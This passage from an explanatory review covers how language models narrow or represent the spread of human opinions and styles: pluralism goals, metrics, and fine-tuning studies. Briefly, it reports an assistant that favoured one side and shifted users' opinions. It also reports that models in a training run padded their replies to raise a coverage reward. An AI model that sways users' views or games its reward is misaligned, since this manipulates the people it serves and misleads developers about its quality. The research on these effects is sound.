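If the pressure to conform differs between writers, those who conform less have more influence on the shared style, because each writer's preference counts in proportion to 1 − λ. If 90 writers have a λ of 0.9 and 10 writers don't conform at all, the 90 have a combined weight of 9 and the 10 have a weight of 10. A tenth of the writers then determine just over half of the shared style. This result assumes that retraining averages everyone's writing perfectly. The equations leave out random sampling, which makes rare features vanish in Shumailov and colleagues' work.

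Personalization gives each writer her own version of the model, which learns partly from her writing and partly from everyone's. Let ρ be the share of this feedback that comes from her own writing. If all writers have the same λ, below 1, the equations imply that styles stop changing when

Remaining gap = original gap × (1 − λ) / (1 − λρ)

For the two writers in the example, with λ still at 0.75, the result is:

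| Feedback from the writer's own text (ρ) | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15 points |
| 50% | 24 points |
| 90% | 46 points |
| 100% | 60 points |

Personalization preserves all of the difference between writers only if each writer's model learns from her alone. When half of the feedback comes from the writer, personalization restores only 9 of the 45 lost points. If the pressure to conform is total (λ = 1), even a little feedback from the whole population eventually makes everyone's style the same. With purely personal feedback, each writer and her model instead settle on a style of their own, somewhere between their two starting points.

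Thejaswi and colleagues also consider what happens when writers choose how much to conform. A writer gains from sounding clear and fluent, but she doesn't consider how others benefit from the variety she adds. She may therefore conform more than is best for everyone. The researchers call the resulting loss the "price of monoculture."

Their simulations use artificial data, so the values of λ and ρ for real writers are unknown. The model also covers style but not opinions, and it assumes that a writer's preferred style never changes, though preferences may be less stable. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which 1,506 people wrote about a debated question, some of them with an assistant that favored one side. The assistant shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterward.

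## Should a model's answers match the population's proportions?

A model that gives an answer less often than people do is at fault only if it ought to give it as often as they do. Distributional alignment is the degree to which a model's response distribution matches that of a stated population. A close match is one possible goal, and Sorensen and colleagues set it beside two others. They call all three kinds of pluralism:

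- Distributional pluralism: the model is as likely to give each answer as the population is.
- Overton pluralism: the model presents all the reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policy ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism: the model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user or developer specifies.

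Suppose a thousand people ask a chatbot how best to reduce income inequality, and the public is divided as in the survey:

| Goal | What the thousand users get |
|---|---|
| Distributional | About 550 get a higher minimum wage (A), 200 get education (B), 150 a basic income (C) and 100 lower taxes (D) |
| Overton | All of them get a reply that explains A, B, C and D |
| Steerable | Each gets the answer that fits the perspective she asks for, such as D for "answer as a supporter of lower taxes" |

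The goals can conflict. A model that explains all four remedies every time never recommends A alone, as 55% of respondents did.

Steering serves minorities well when they ask for it, but a user can't ask for a view she has never heard of. Steering can also move a model's answers further from a group's real ones. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn against counting any change in a model's answers as success. Suppose 40% of small-business owners favor D, and a model gives D 1% of the time by default but 99% of the time when told to answer as a business owner. Steering has moved it from 39 points too low to 59 points too high. Wu and Bodhwani therefore compare the model's distance from the group's real answers before and after steering. They also recommend testing questions on which groups hardly differ, because steering should barely change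 a good model's answers to them.

### The case for proportional answers

The case for matching is strongest when a model is used for simulation. Sorensen and colleagues mention testing survey questions on a model before asking people, and modeling how a population behaves. For these uses, the model's answers must reflect the 10% who choose D, as well as people's mistakes. Most objections to matching don't apply here, because nobody takes a simulated respondent's answer as advice.

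Matching also keeps minority views in circulation. If a thousand people used a model to draft letters to a newspaper about inequality, proportional answers would put D in about a hundred letters. A model that always chose A would make the public look unanimous to readers.

A model that always gives the most common answer could also help make the public unanimous. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, an assistant that favored one side shifted its users' opinions. Suppose that each year a random tenth of the public asks a model about inequality and adopts its answer. If the model always answers A, support for A rises from 55% to 84% in ten years, and support for D falls from 10% to 3.5%. If the model gives each answer in proportion to its public support, the shares stay the same on average. People don't change their minds this easily, but a smaller effect would shift opinion in the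 same direction.

Sorensen and colleagues also make an argument about decisions, citing Bommasani and colleagues (2021) on the unfairness that results when many decision makers use the same algorithm. Suppose one recruiter in five would like an unusual job application. An applicant who sends it to ten employers with separate recruiters has an 89% chance that at least one of them likes it. If all ten employers use a model that always applies the majority's taste, she has no chance. A model that decided at random, favoring the application one time in five, would restore the 89% chance, but applicants could reasonably object to employers who decide at random.

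### Correct answers and harmful views

On questions with a correct answer, such as 17 times 6, a model that matches the population's proportions copies people's mistakes. Contested questions have factual parts too. Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is partly a matter of evidence, and the share of the public that believes it does is a poor guide to the answer.

Matching also reproduces harmful views as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a developer could first limit the model to reasonable answers, then match the proportions among those. But they count an answer as reasonable if a significant part of the population agrees with it, so a popular harmful view would pass. Only the further restrictions they allow, for instance on safety grounds, would keep it out. A popularity threshold can also exclude harmless minority answers. For example, a threshold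 of 12% support would exclude D.

### Whose proportions, and when?

Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population should be for a general model like ChatGPT, and offer no answer. The choice can matter more than the quality of the match. Suppose the survey's respondents consist of a younger and an older half:

| Answer | Younger half | Older half | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 55% |
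| B | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 28% | 2% | 15% |
| D | 2% | 18% | 10% |

A model can perfectly match the proportions of the whole population, the younger half, or the older half, but the results differ. Matching everyone makes it give D five times as often as younger people do. Matching the younger half nearly eliminates D, and matching the older half nearly eliminates C.

Narrower groups describe people better, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that these groups contain fewer respondents, so a survey can miss a group's rarer answers by chance. A developer who treated the survey as exact would train the model to omit those answers. For many open-ended requests, there are no data on how often people give each response.

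Proportions also go out of date. If a successful trial doubled support for a basic income, a model that still matched the old shares would give C half as often as people do. And if people partly form their opinions by asking the model, its answers would pull those opinions back toward the old shares.

### The user who sees one draw

If a model answers in proportion to the population, one user in ten gets D, with no sign that nine in ten people would have chosen something else. The user may take the reply as the model's considered judgment, whereas someone who asks a passerby knows she is hearing one person's opinion. Another sample from the same model could have recommended something different. Sorensen and colleagues note that models already give advice confidently but inconsistently, and cite research showing that this affects users' judgments.

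This is a strong objection to matching as a way of informing individuals. It doesn't weaken the argument about public opinion, because a thousand different draws still don't push everyone toward A. A developer could reduce the harm by making each reply state how many people share the view it gives. But a reader told that only 10% of people favor D has reason to ask what the others favor, and answering that leads to Overton pluralism.

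### How much variation a task needs

In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) argues that variation in a model's answers is neither good nor bad in itself. Its value depends on the purpose of the task, and the paper distinguishes four kinds of purpose, one for each word of the title:

| Context | Purpose | How variation counts |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional ("magic") | Usefulness and novelty | Mostly good, as creativity |
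| Epistemic ("madness") | Correct facts and reasoning | Bad, as error or invention |
| Safety ("heaven") | Keeping to the rules however the user asks | Bad, as unreliability |
| Societal ("sin") | Fair representation | Good; too little erases or stereotypes groups |

Some parts of an answer should stay the same for everyone while others vary. When someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, the facts about drug interactions and the warnings about dosage should be the same every time, but the range of treatments should be wide. When users ask about income inequality, they should all get the same figures for current incomes, but the remedies can vary.

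Dhingra also distinguishes variation between users from variation between one user's requests. Different people may need different conversations, but each person expects a model to be consistent with their earlier requests. Businesses often want everyone to get the same answer, and consider a customer-service chatbot faulty if it answers the same question differently.

Training a model for one purpose can make it worse at another. For example, Dhingra cites Mire and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models penalize African American English. A model trained with these reward models may then avoid the dialect when responding to users who write in it, although the dialect has nothing to do with safety.

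The framework explains why a single setting for all prompts, such as the β of RLHF, is a poor fit. It doesn't determine what the setting should be, and Dhingra acknowledges that it reveals conflicts without resolving them. It can also indicate whether answers should be more or less varied, but not by how much. Fair representation requires more variety than always answering A, but a model could provide that either by matching the survey's shares or by giving each remedy 25% of the time.

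### Why a better match score can hide a loss

Santurkar and colleagues warn against treating OpinionQA, their collection of poll questions, as "a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". They intend it as a probe for developers and users to find groups that a model represents badly. A model that matched people perfectly would also reproduce their biases, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion at the same time.

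Even a developer who accepts the target can lose a minority by pursuing the score. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which a model comes close to a group's answers overall while never giving one that a tenth of the group chose. The same can happen in the income survey:

| Answer | People | Model that omits D | Model that favors A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 60% | 70% |
| B | 20% | 22% | 13% |
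| C | 15% | 18% | 10% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Total variation distance | | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The model that omits D has the better score, even though the other model gives all four answers. Forward KL would reverse the ranking because it is infinite for the model that omits D. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting missing and rare answers separately from the overall distance.

A model can match the overall proportions exactly and still be wrong about every group. In another of their examples, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer an option. A model that swaps these two figures still gets the overall 50% right, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

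### One reply that covers several views

Overton pluralism avoids the problem of the single draw, because every user who asks about inequality sees D. Lake and colleagues found that tuned models already move in this direction on some disputed questions. Measuring how well they do it takes two numbers, which Wu and Bodhwani call coverage and validity. Coverage is the share of people's views that a reply includes, and validity is the share of the reply's views that people actually hold. A reply that explains A, B and C along with two proposals that nobody supports has 75% coverage and 60% validity.

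Coverage counts each view once, however many people hold it, so omitting D lowers the score as much as omitting A. That protects small minorities better than measuring the distance between proportions does. However, the result depends on how finely researchers divide the views. If they split A into support for a national minimum wage and support for local ones, the same reply's score can change even though nobody's opinion has.

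Researchers have built two benchmarks on this idea. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) reports a study with 1,208 participants in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured the proportion of acceptable perspectives that a model's response includes. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes Mundada and colleagues' PluralEval, which extracts opinions from online discussions, groups similar ones, and has a language model judge which groups a reply expresses. *Narrowing the Horizon* objects that such studies don't discuss which topics are missing. A reply with 75% coverage could leave out the most popular remedy or the least popular one.

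*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* points out that adding a perspective always improves Poole-Dayan and colleagues' score, but can make another group approve of the reply less. Longer replies are also harder to read. Including more views can also create false balance, by giving a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, though they note that current models do this poorly.

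### Training a model to include more views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to cover several views even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Their data paired social situations with perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed. They removed near-duplicates and made sure that every situation had at least five perspectives. The models first learned from examples to list the perspectives and then summarize them. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a reply could earn up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for keeping its perspectives distinct, and 0.2 for format.

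A matching rule ensures that repeating a perspective earns no extra credit. A perspective in the reply counts only if it and a reference perspective are each other's closest match, and once paired, neither can match anything else. Suppose the reference views on inequality are A, B, C and D. A reply that lists A three times in different words, along with B and C, covers three of the four views, and only three of its five entries are distinct.

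With this reward, mode-seeking can make a model's style uniform without removing any of the views. If the highest-scoring reply contains all four remedies, a model that always gives that reply still shows everyone D.

The table compares a trained model with two models explicitly told to cover several perspectives. The first test measures how strongly each reply implies the reference views. The second is an adjusted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, which the researchers did not use in training.

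| Model | Fu and colleagues' own test (0–100) | Outside benchmark (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with instructions | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, with instructions | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly improved the small model on both tests, but it beat the much larger GPT-5.4 only on the test that resembled its training data. Even on that test, its score fell from 57.8 on situations with five reference perspectives to a low of 41.2 on those with ten.

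When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for distinctness in an experiment with a smaller model, the replies kept getting longer during training, apparently because padding raised their coverage. Giving distinctness as much weight as coverage made the perspectives slightly more distinct but reduced the test score on situations with five perspectives from 54.6 to 43.7.

The reward also promotes coverage without penalizing perspectives that nobody holds, as long as they differ from the others in the reply. A language model wrote the reference perspectives, so a view that it left out can't earn any reward. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the collection may be biased toward the values of majority groups.

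### Minorities in summaries of public debate

Governments that consult the public may want a model to condense thousands of comments into one document that must cover several views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models do this. The researchers collected Americans' opinions on ten public questions and had other people rate summaries of those opinions. They used the ratings to train a judge model that scores, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion.

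To study how well models' summaries represent minority opinions, researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI is changing people's lives. Participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Every model's summaries represented the participants who said yes less well than they represented the others. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst models differed by 0.05 to 0.1 in how well they represented opinions overall.

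People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also used a program to find opinions that were unusual in content. On tariffs, it looked for unusual reasoning among people on the same side, such as the argument that tariffs restart conversations about race. Most models represented these opinions less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For random groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

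The two methods identified mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. One self-identified minority participant wrote that she wasn't sure what tariffs would do and that more data was needed, a view many others shared. The researchers suggest that such participants express themselves less confidently, which makes their opinions easier to overlook.

Hesitant wording could also affect the judge model, whose scores have a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's, compared with 0.20 for the best general-purpose model the researchers tried. If the judge underrates vague or unusual opinions, some of the gap comes from the measurement. Comparing random groups can't rule this out, because they contain the usual mix of opinions. The researchers did not ask the minority participants to rate the summaries of the 1,000 opinions.

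Proportional treatment may also produce lower scores for rare opinions. If 10% of participants share an unusual argument, a 200-word summary that allocates space in proportion to support gives it 20 words, barely enough to state the argument and too few to include the reasons behind it.

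## Can training on human answers restore the minority share?

One of the Olmo models that Karouzos and colleagues studied lost most of its variety when it was fine-tuned on examples from only two other language models. Fine-tuning on a whole population's answers should have the opposite effect. If the examples contain each answer as often as people gave it, a model minimizes its loss by giving each answer in the same proportion as people did.

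The loss on one example is −ln M(x), where M(x) is the probability the model assigns to the recorded answer. The average loss over all respondents equals the forward KL between people and model plus the entropy of people's answers, which training can't change. The table gives the average loss for the income survey, first when the training data includes everyone's answers and then when it includes only the most common answer.

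| Model | Loss on everyone's answers | Loss if every example is A |
|---|---|---|
| Gives A, B, C and D in the human proportions | 1.17 | 0.60 |
| Gives each answer 25% of the time | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Gives A 99% of the time | 2.57 | 0.01 |

The model that nearly always gives A does worst in the first column and best in the second. Both columns use the same training method, so whether a model still gives B, C and D depends on the data.

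### Fine-tuning on opinion polls

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* with SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 poll questions and about 70,000 response distributions. Each distribution shows how one group of Americans, such as Republicans or people with low incomes, answered one question. The researchers used 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center for training and 133 from the General Social Survey for testing. Each prompt names a group and asks a question. Training adjusts the model's probabilities for the option letters to reduce their forward KL divergence from the group's real answer shares.

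They then tested four base models on about 500 OpinionQA questions that were not in the training data. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the groups' answers. Choosing every option equally often scores 0.178. Random resamples of the survey's respondents score 0.031, so sampling error alone accounts for about that much.

| Model | Best prompt, no fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
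|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

Suh and colleagues report a reduction of 32% to 46%. Based on the distances in the table, the reduction is 32% to 40%, and it is larger only when compared with weaker prompts. In every model, more than half of the gap between the best prompt and the sampling error remained after training.

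The researchers also trained Llama-2-7B on the same questions with only each group's most common answer as the target. Its distance was 0.163, only slightly below the 0.173 without any training. When they instead repeated each answer in the training data in proportion to its share, the distance fell to 0.107, almost the same as with the exact percentages. This is strong evidence that most of the gain came from including the minority answers, since training on the same questions without them helped little.

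Fine-tuning also worked on a model that had already been through RLHF. Llama-2-7B-chat started at a distance of 0.308, much worse than giving every answer equal probability, because it put most of its probability on one letter. After fine-tuning, it reached 0.109, close to the base model's 0.106. The gap was larger on the General Social Survey questions, where it reached 0.148 compared with the base model's 0.121.

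### How often two answers coincide

A large Wasserstein distance can mean that a model has the wrong majority or that its answers vary too little. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure only the variation. Their collision probability is the chance that two independent answers to the same question are the same:

Collision probability = Σ M(x)²

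The probability that two randomly chosen answers match is 0.375 for the respondents in the income survey and 0.980 for a model that gives A 99% of the time. The collision ratio is the model's figure divided by the human one, here 0.980 / 0.375, or 2.6. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's, and a ratio below 1 means they vary more. A model that gives each of the four answers equally often has a ratio of 0.25 / 0.375, or 0.67.

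A model can have a ratio close to 1 and still omit some minority answers entirely. If it gives A 50% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and never gives D, its collision probability is 0.38 and its ratio is 1.01.

Skobelev and colleagues use this measure to ask whether fine-tuning itself pushes models toward repetition. Imagine that a developer trains many copies of a model, each on a different random sample of human answers. Let b(x) be the copies' average probability of an answer minus its human share P(x). The copies' average collision probability is then

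Σ P(x)² + variance + Σ b(x)² + 2 Σ P(x) × b(x)

The variance term measures how much the copies differ from one another. It can't be negative, so random error makes models more repetitive on average, even when the copies' average is exactly right. Suppose one copy gives A 65% of the time and B 10%, another gives A 45% and B 30%, and both get C and D right. Their collision probabilities are 0.465 and 0.325, which average 0.395 instead of 0.375.

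The squared bias can't be negative either. The last term can, and it is negative when a model gives the popular answers too rarely. For single models with no variance, the terms are:

| Model | Squared bias | Last term | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives A 99% of the time | +0.263 | +0.342 | 0.980 |
| Gives each answer 25% of the time | +0.125 | −0.250 | 0.250 |

Fine-tuning can therefore leave a model too repetitive or too varied, depending on where it started and how much data it has seen.

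Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the two collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the forward KL. A collision is an event involving a pair of answers, and the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event differ by at most the distributions' total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2). A pair of independent answers has twice the KL of one answer, so the bound for a pair is √(2KL/2) = √KL.

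The bound is uninformative for the model that gives A 99% of the time. The model's forward KL is 1.41, which limits the difference in collision probability to 1.19, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. If training lowers the KL to 0.01, the model's collision probability must be between 0.275 and 0.475. For long texts the bound is usually uninformative, because the KL adds up over every token. A model can also have a low KL and still underrepresent very small minorities. Halving the share of an answer that 1% of people give, and raising the others in proportion, adds only 0.002 nats to the KL.

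### Models that vary too much

To measure the terms directly, Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. For the first language, the models started from random settings and varied too much when trained on the smallest amount of data, but too little with most larger amounts. For the second, the models started with a strong preference for a few common tokens, and after training on 500 examples they were about 4.5 times as repetitive as the language.

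The researchers then fine-tuned four small chat models on answers to the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each example was one respondent's answer to one question, with a prompt describing their demographic group. The table gives the median collision ratio across combinations of question and group.

| Model | General Social Survey, before | World Values Survey, before | Election Studies, before | All three, after the most data |
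|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.99–1.02 |

Training on a small number of examples can move a model away from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B started almost at the human level on the General Social Survey, but its ratio rose to 2.22 with small training sets before falling again with larger ones. With more than about 3,000 examples, all the models stayed within 10% of the human level. The largest training sets had between 1.5 and 4.7 million examples.

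The median total variation distance between the models' answers and people's also fell, from between 0.32 and 0.76 to between 0.06 and 0.11. The models with better ratios therefore came closer to people in which answers they favored, as well as in how much their answers varied.

However, the researchers tested the models on the same questions and groups used in training. The median ratios were 1.03 to 1.08 against respondents whose answers were not used in training. This shows that a model can learn the shares for a question from some of the people who answered it. SubPOP is better evidence that a model can predict the shares for questions it has never seen.

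On programming problems, two of the models were more varied than people before fine-tuning. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on Python programs from CodeNet, a collection of people's solutions to programming contests. Two long programs are almost never identical, so instead of the collision probability they used the average similarity between programs. They represented each program as a tree of its operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. The fewer the edits relative to the size of the trees, the higher the similarity.

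Fine-tuning moved the models' median ratios toward the human level. The two Qwen models rose from 0.74 and 0.84 to 0.92 and 1.00, and the two Gemma models fell from 1.04 and 1.64, both to 0.97.

Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from incorrect programs. Before fine-tuning, only 43% of one model's outputs and 14% of the other's were valid Python, and the researchers could compare only those. The contest had accepted all the human programs they used, but they did not check whether the models' programs solved the problem. There are many more ways to write a wrong program than a right one, so mistakes can easily make a model's programs look more varied than the human ones.

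### Why preference training can undo it

These results are consistent with the collapse under RLHF because fine-tuning and RLHF have different optima. With enough data, fine-tuning approaches the distribution of its examples, while RLHF approaches Ref(x) × e^(r(x)/β) however much data there is. Skobelev and colleagues split the collision gap into the difference between the trained model and the best model under its objective, which more data can shrink, and the difference between that best model and people, which remains.

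If fine-tuning works perfectly, the model gives A, B, C and D in the survey's proportions. If the developer then applies RLHF with β = 0.1 and raters whose preferences follow the same proportions, the optimum is proportional to P(x)¹¹, where P(x) is the human share of each answer. One factor of P(x) comes from the reference model and ten come from the rewards. B falls from 20% to about one answer in 68,000. With a reference model that gave all four answers equally often, B would be about one in 25,000. The accurate reference model makes B rarer because it already gives A more often than B.

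A developer could avoid this by changing the preference objective, as Soft Preference Learning and MARA do, or by fine-tuning on human answers last. In the survey experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat and the Gemma and Qwen models, fine-tuning on human answers came last. Neither Suh and colleagues nor Skobelev and colleagues applied preference training afterward, so they did not measure how much of the recovered minority share would remain.

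The closest evidence concerns conversational style. In *PolyAlign*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried to make models reply as people do in each kind of conversation, instead of using one assistant style everywhere. They grouped English and Chinese conversations by language, type of response, length and whether they had one turn or several, then fine-tuned with the same total weight on each group. If there are 900 long explanations and 100 short chat replies, each explanation gets a weight of about 0.56 and each chat reply a weight of 5, so each group has a total weight of 500.

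PolyAlign then adds a version of DPO that also penalizes responses whose features, such as length, are unusual for the bucket. The table shows how similar the models' responses were to human ones, as measured by MAUVE, where higher scores mean greater similarity. The averages cover four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters in two languages.

| Training | Average similarity | Range |
|---|---|---|
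| None beyond the original model | 0.62 | 0.36–0.81 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.92 | 0.88–0.95 |
| Fine-tuning with equal weight for each bucket | 0.93 | 0.87–0.97 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.34–0.87 |
| PolyAlign's version of DPO | 0.79 | 0.71–0.85 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on human responses produced most of the gain. Weighting the buckets equally raised similarity for all four models in Chinese but lowered it for all four in English. In all eight settings, DPO scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning, and PolyAlign's version of DPO scored lower than its version of fine-tuning. This fits the prediction that preference training pulls a model away from the human distribution, and PolyAlign's extra penalty seems to limit this effect.

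The penalty is not designed to protect unusual styles, though. By default, it counts a feature as normal if its value falls between the 10th and 90th percentiles of human responses. The shortest and longest tenths of human replies therefore count as departures from human style, while a model that always wrote replies of typical length would incur no length penalty.

### Averaging over simulated perspectives

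Another approach leaves the model unchanged and, like verbalized sampling, needs no new training data. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates a country's answers from many simulated perspectives. For each question, a language model chooses which traits matter, such as religion or education in addition to age and gender. The software combines these traits to define groups, and a model writes several different perspectives for each group. A model then answers the question from each perspective, and the software averages the option probabilities, first within groups and then across them.

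Disagreement is common in the data they used. GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey results, has 28,763 combinations of question and country. In 56.8% of them, no option has more than 60% support. The income survey, where A has 55%, would be one of these.

Wu and colleagues measured the overall distance from the real shares and, separately, the error on every option except the most popular. On divided questions, their method did better on both measures than a plain prompt or Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on text from different communities. Its overall distance was 8% to 26% smaller than Modular Pluralism's.

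Some of the improvement on divided questions could come from added spread alone, since any average of many different predictions is flatter than most of them. But the method's answers stayed concentrated on questions where the public mostly agreed, which would not happen if it simply flattened every answer. The gain was also not limited to national totals. When the researchers compared the simulated groups with real respondents who had the same traits, the distance was 0.27 with several perspectives per group and 0.38 with only one.

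Giving every group the same weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated size, which fits poorly with the idea that the method reconstructs a population. Wu and colleagues found that the model's errors tended to be larger for the larger groups, and equal weights reduce those groups' influence.

### New questions and small groups

Fine-tuning does not always carry over to new questions. Wu and colleagues compared their method with one by Cao and colleagues (2025), which fine-tunes a model on the answer shares for some GlobalOpinionQA questions. The table gives the distance from people's answers on questions outside the training set; lower is better.

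| Model | Plain prompt | Fine-tuned on survey shares | Demographic Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.327 | 0.217 | 0.292 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.417 | 0.362 | 0.272 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.394 | 0.539 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.406 | 0.314 | 0.281 |

Fine-tuning gave the best result in the table for Mistral-7B, but made Qwen2.5-7B perform worse than it did with a plain prompt. The recipe may have suited Qwen2.5-7B badly, and a different one might work. Developers can't assume that fine-tuning has succeeded without testing the model on new questions.

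A smaller experiment was more encouraging. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on OpinionQA. On unseen questions, the fine-tuned model's average Wasserstein distance was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model. Using the best single temperature for all questions reduced the distance only to 0.17. Training on one topic, such as politics or COVID-19, also improved results on nearly every other topic.

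The gain was smaller when the model had to produce its own short answers. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud* that 100 people had answered, such as what people read besides books. The total variation distance on unseen questions fell by only about 0.07, to 0.67. On a fifth of those questions, the model still produced none of the answers people had given.

Both kinds of training had side effects. After training on polls, the model did worse on most topics in a test of general knowledge. After training on *Family Feud*, it did better on that test, but it stopped about a third of its short stories early and regularly left jokes without a punchline. It also told the same story about a girl in a village more often, so matching people on one task made its answers less varied on another.

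In SubPOP, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B generalized fairly well to groups missing from the training data. It closed an average of 43% of the gap between prompting and sampling error for these groups, compared with 47% for groups in the training data. The fine-tuned model also adjusted its answers to the group named in the prompt. Its answers for one level of education were closer to those of people with similar schooling than to those of people with very different schooling, as in the real data. This pattern was absent before fine-tuning.

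Small groups had larger errors. The fine-tuned model's distance was 0.160 for Hindus, who made up 0.9% of respondents in one poll, and 0.097 for white respondents, who made up 66%. But the sampling error was also much larger for Hindus, at 0.079 compared with 0.012. Subtracting it leaves about 0.08 for both groups. This rough correction suggests that much of the difference comes from the survey rather than the model. More training on the same few respondents can't reduce the sampling error.

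### Answers that go together in one person

Even a model that gives each answer to every question in the right proportion can simulate people whose views are too inconsistent. In the example of gun control and abortion, 30% of the public had mixed views. If a model learned the two questions separately and answered each at random in the right proportions, 50% of its simulated people would have mixed views.

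Training on SubPOP can't teach a model which answers tend to come from the same person, because the dataset contains only group totals for each question. Skobelev and colleagues had individual records but also trained on one question at a time. The traits in the prompt only partly link a person's answers. Barrie and Cerina found that models not trained on survey shares simulated people whose opinions were too consistent. Fine-tuning on separate questions could cause the opposite error, giving simulated people too many mixed opinions.

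Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, examined how answers to 193 World Values Survey questions correlate with one another. They compared a model prompted to answer as members of ten groups with OpinionGPT, which was trained on Reddit posts by members of those groups. OpinionGPT came closer to the share of people who gave each answer on individual questions, but the prompted model was slightly better at reproducing the correlations between questions, and neither matched the human pattern.

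These correlations compare the average answers of whole groups, such as Germans and Americans, so they don't show whether one simulated person holds a realistic set of views. OpinionGPT also learned from forum posts rather than survey answers, so the result may not apply to models like those trained on SubPOP. To test individuals, researchers would need to give a model whole questionnaires and count how often each combination of answers occurs. Training could use the same format, with a respondent's earlier answers in the prompt for each new question, so that the model learns what a person who chose D is likely to think about other issues.
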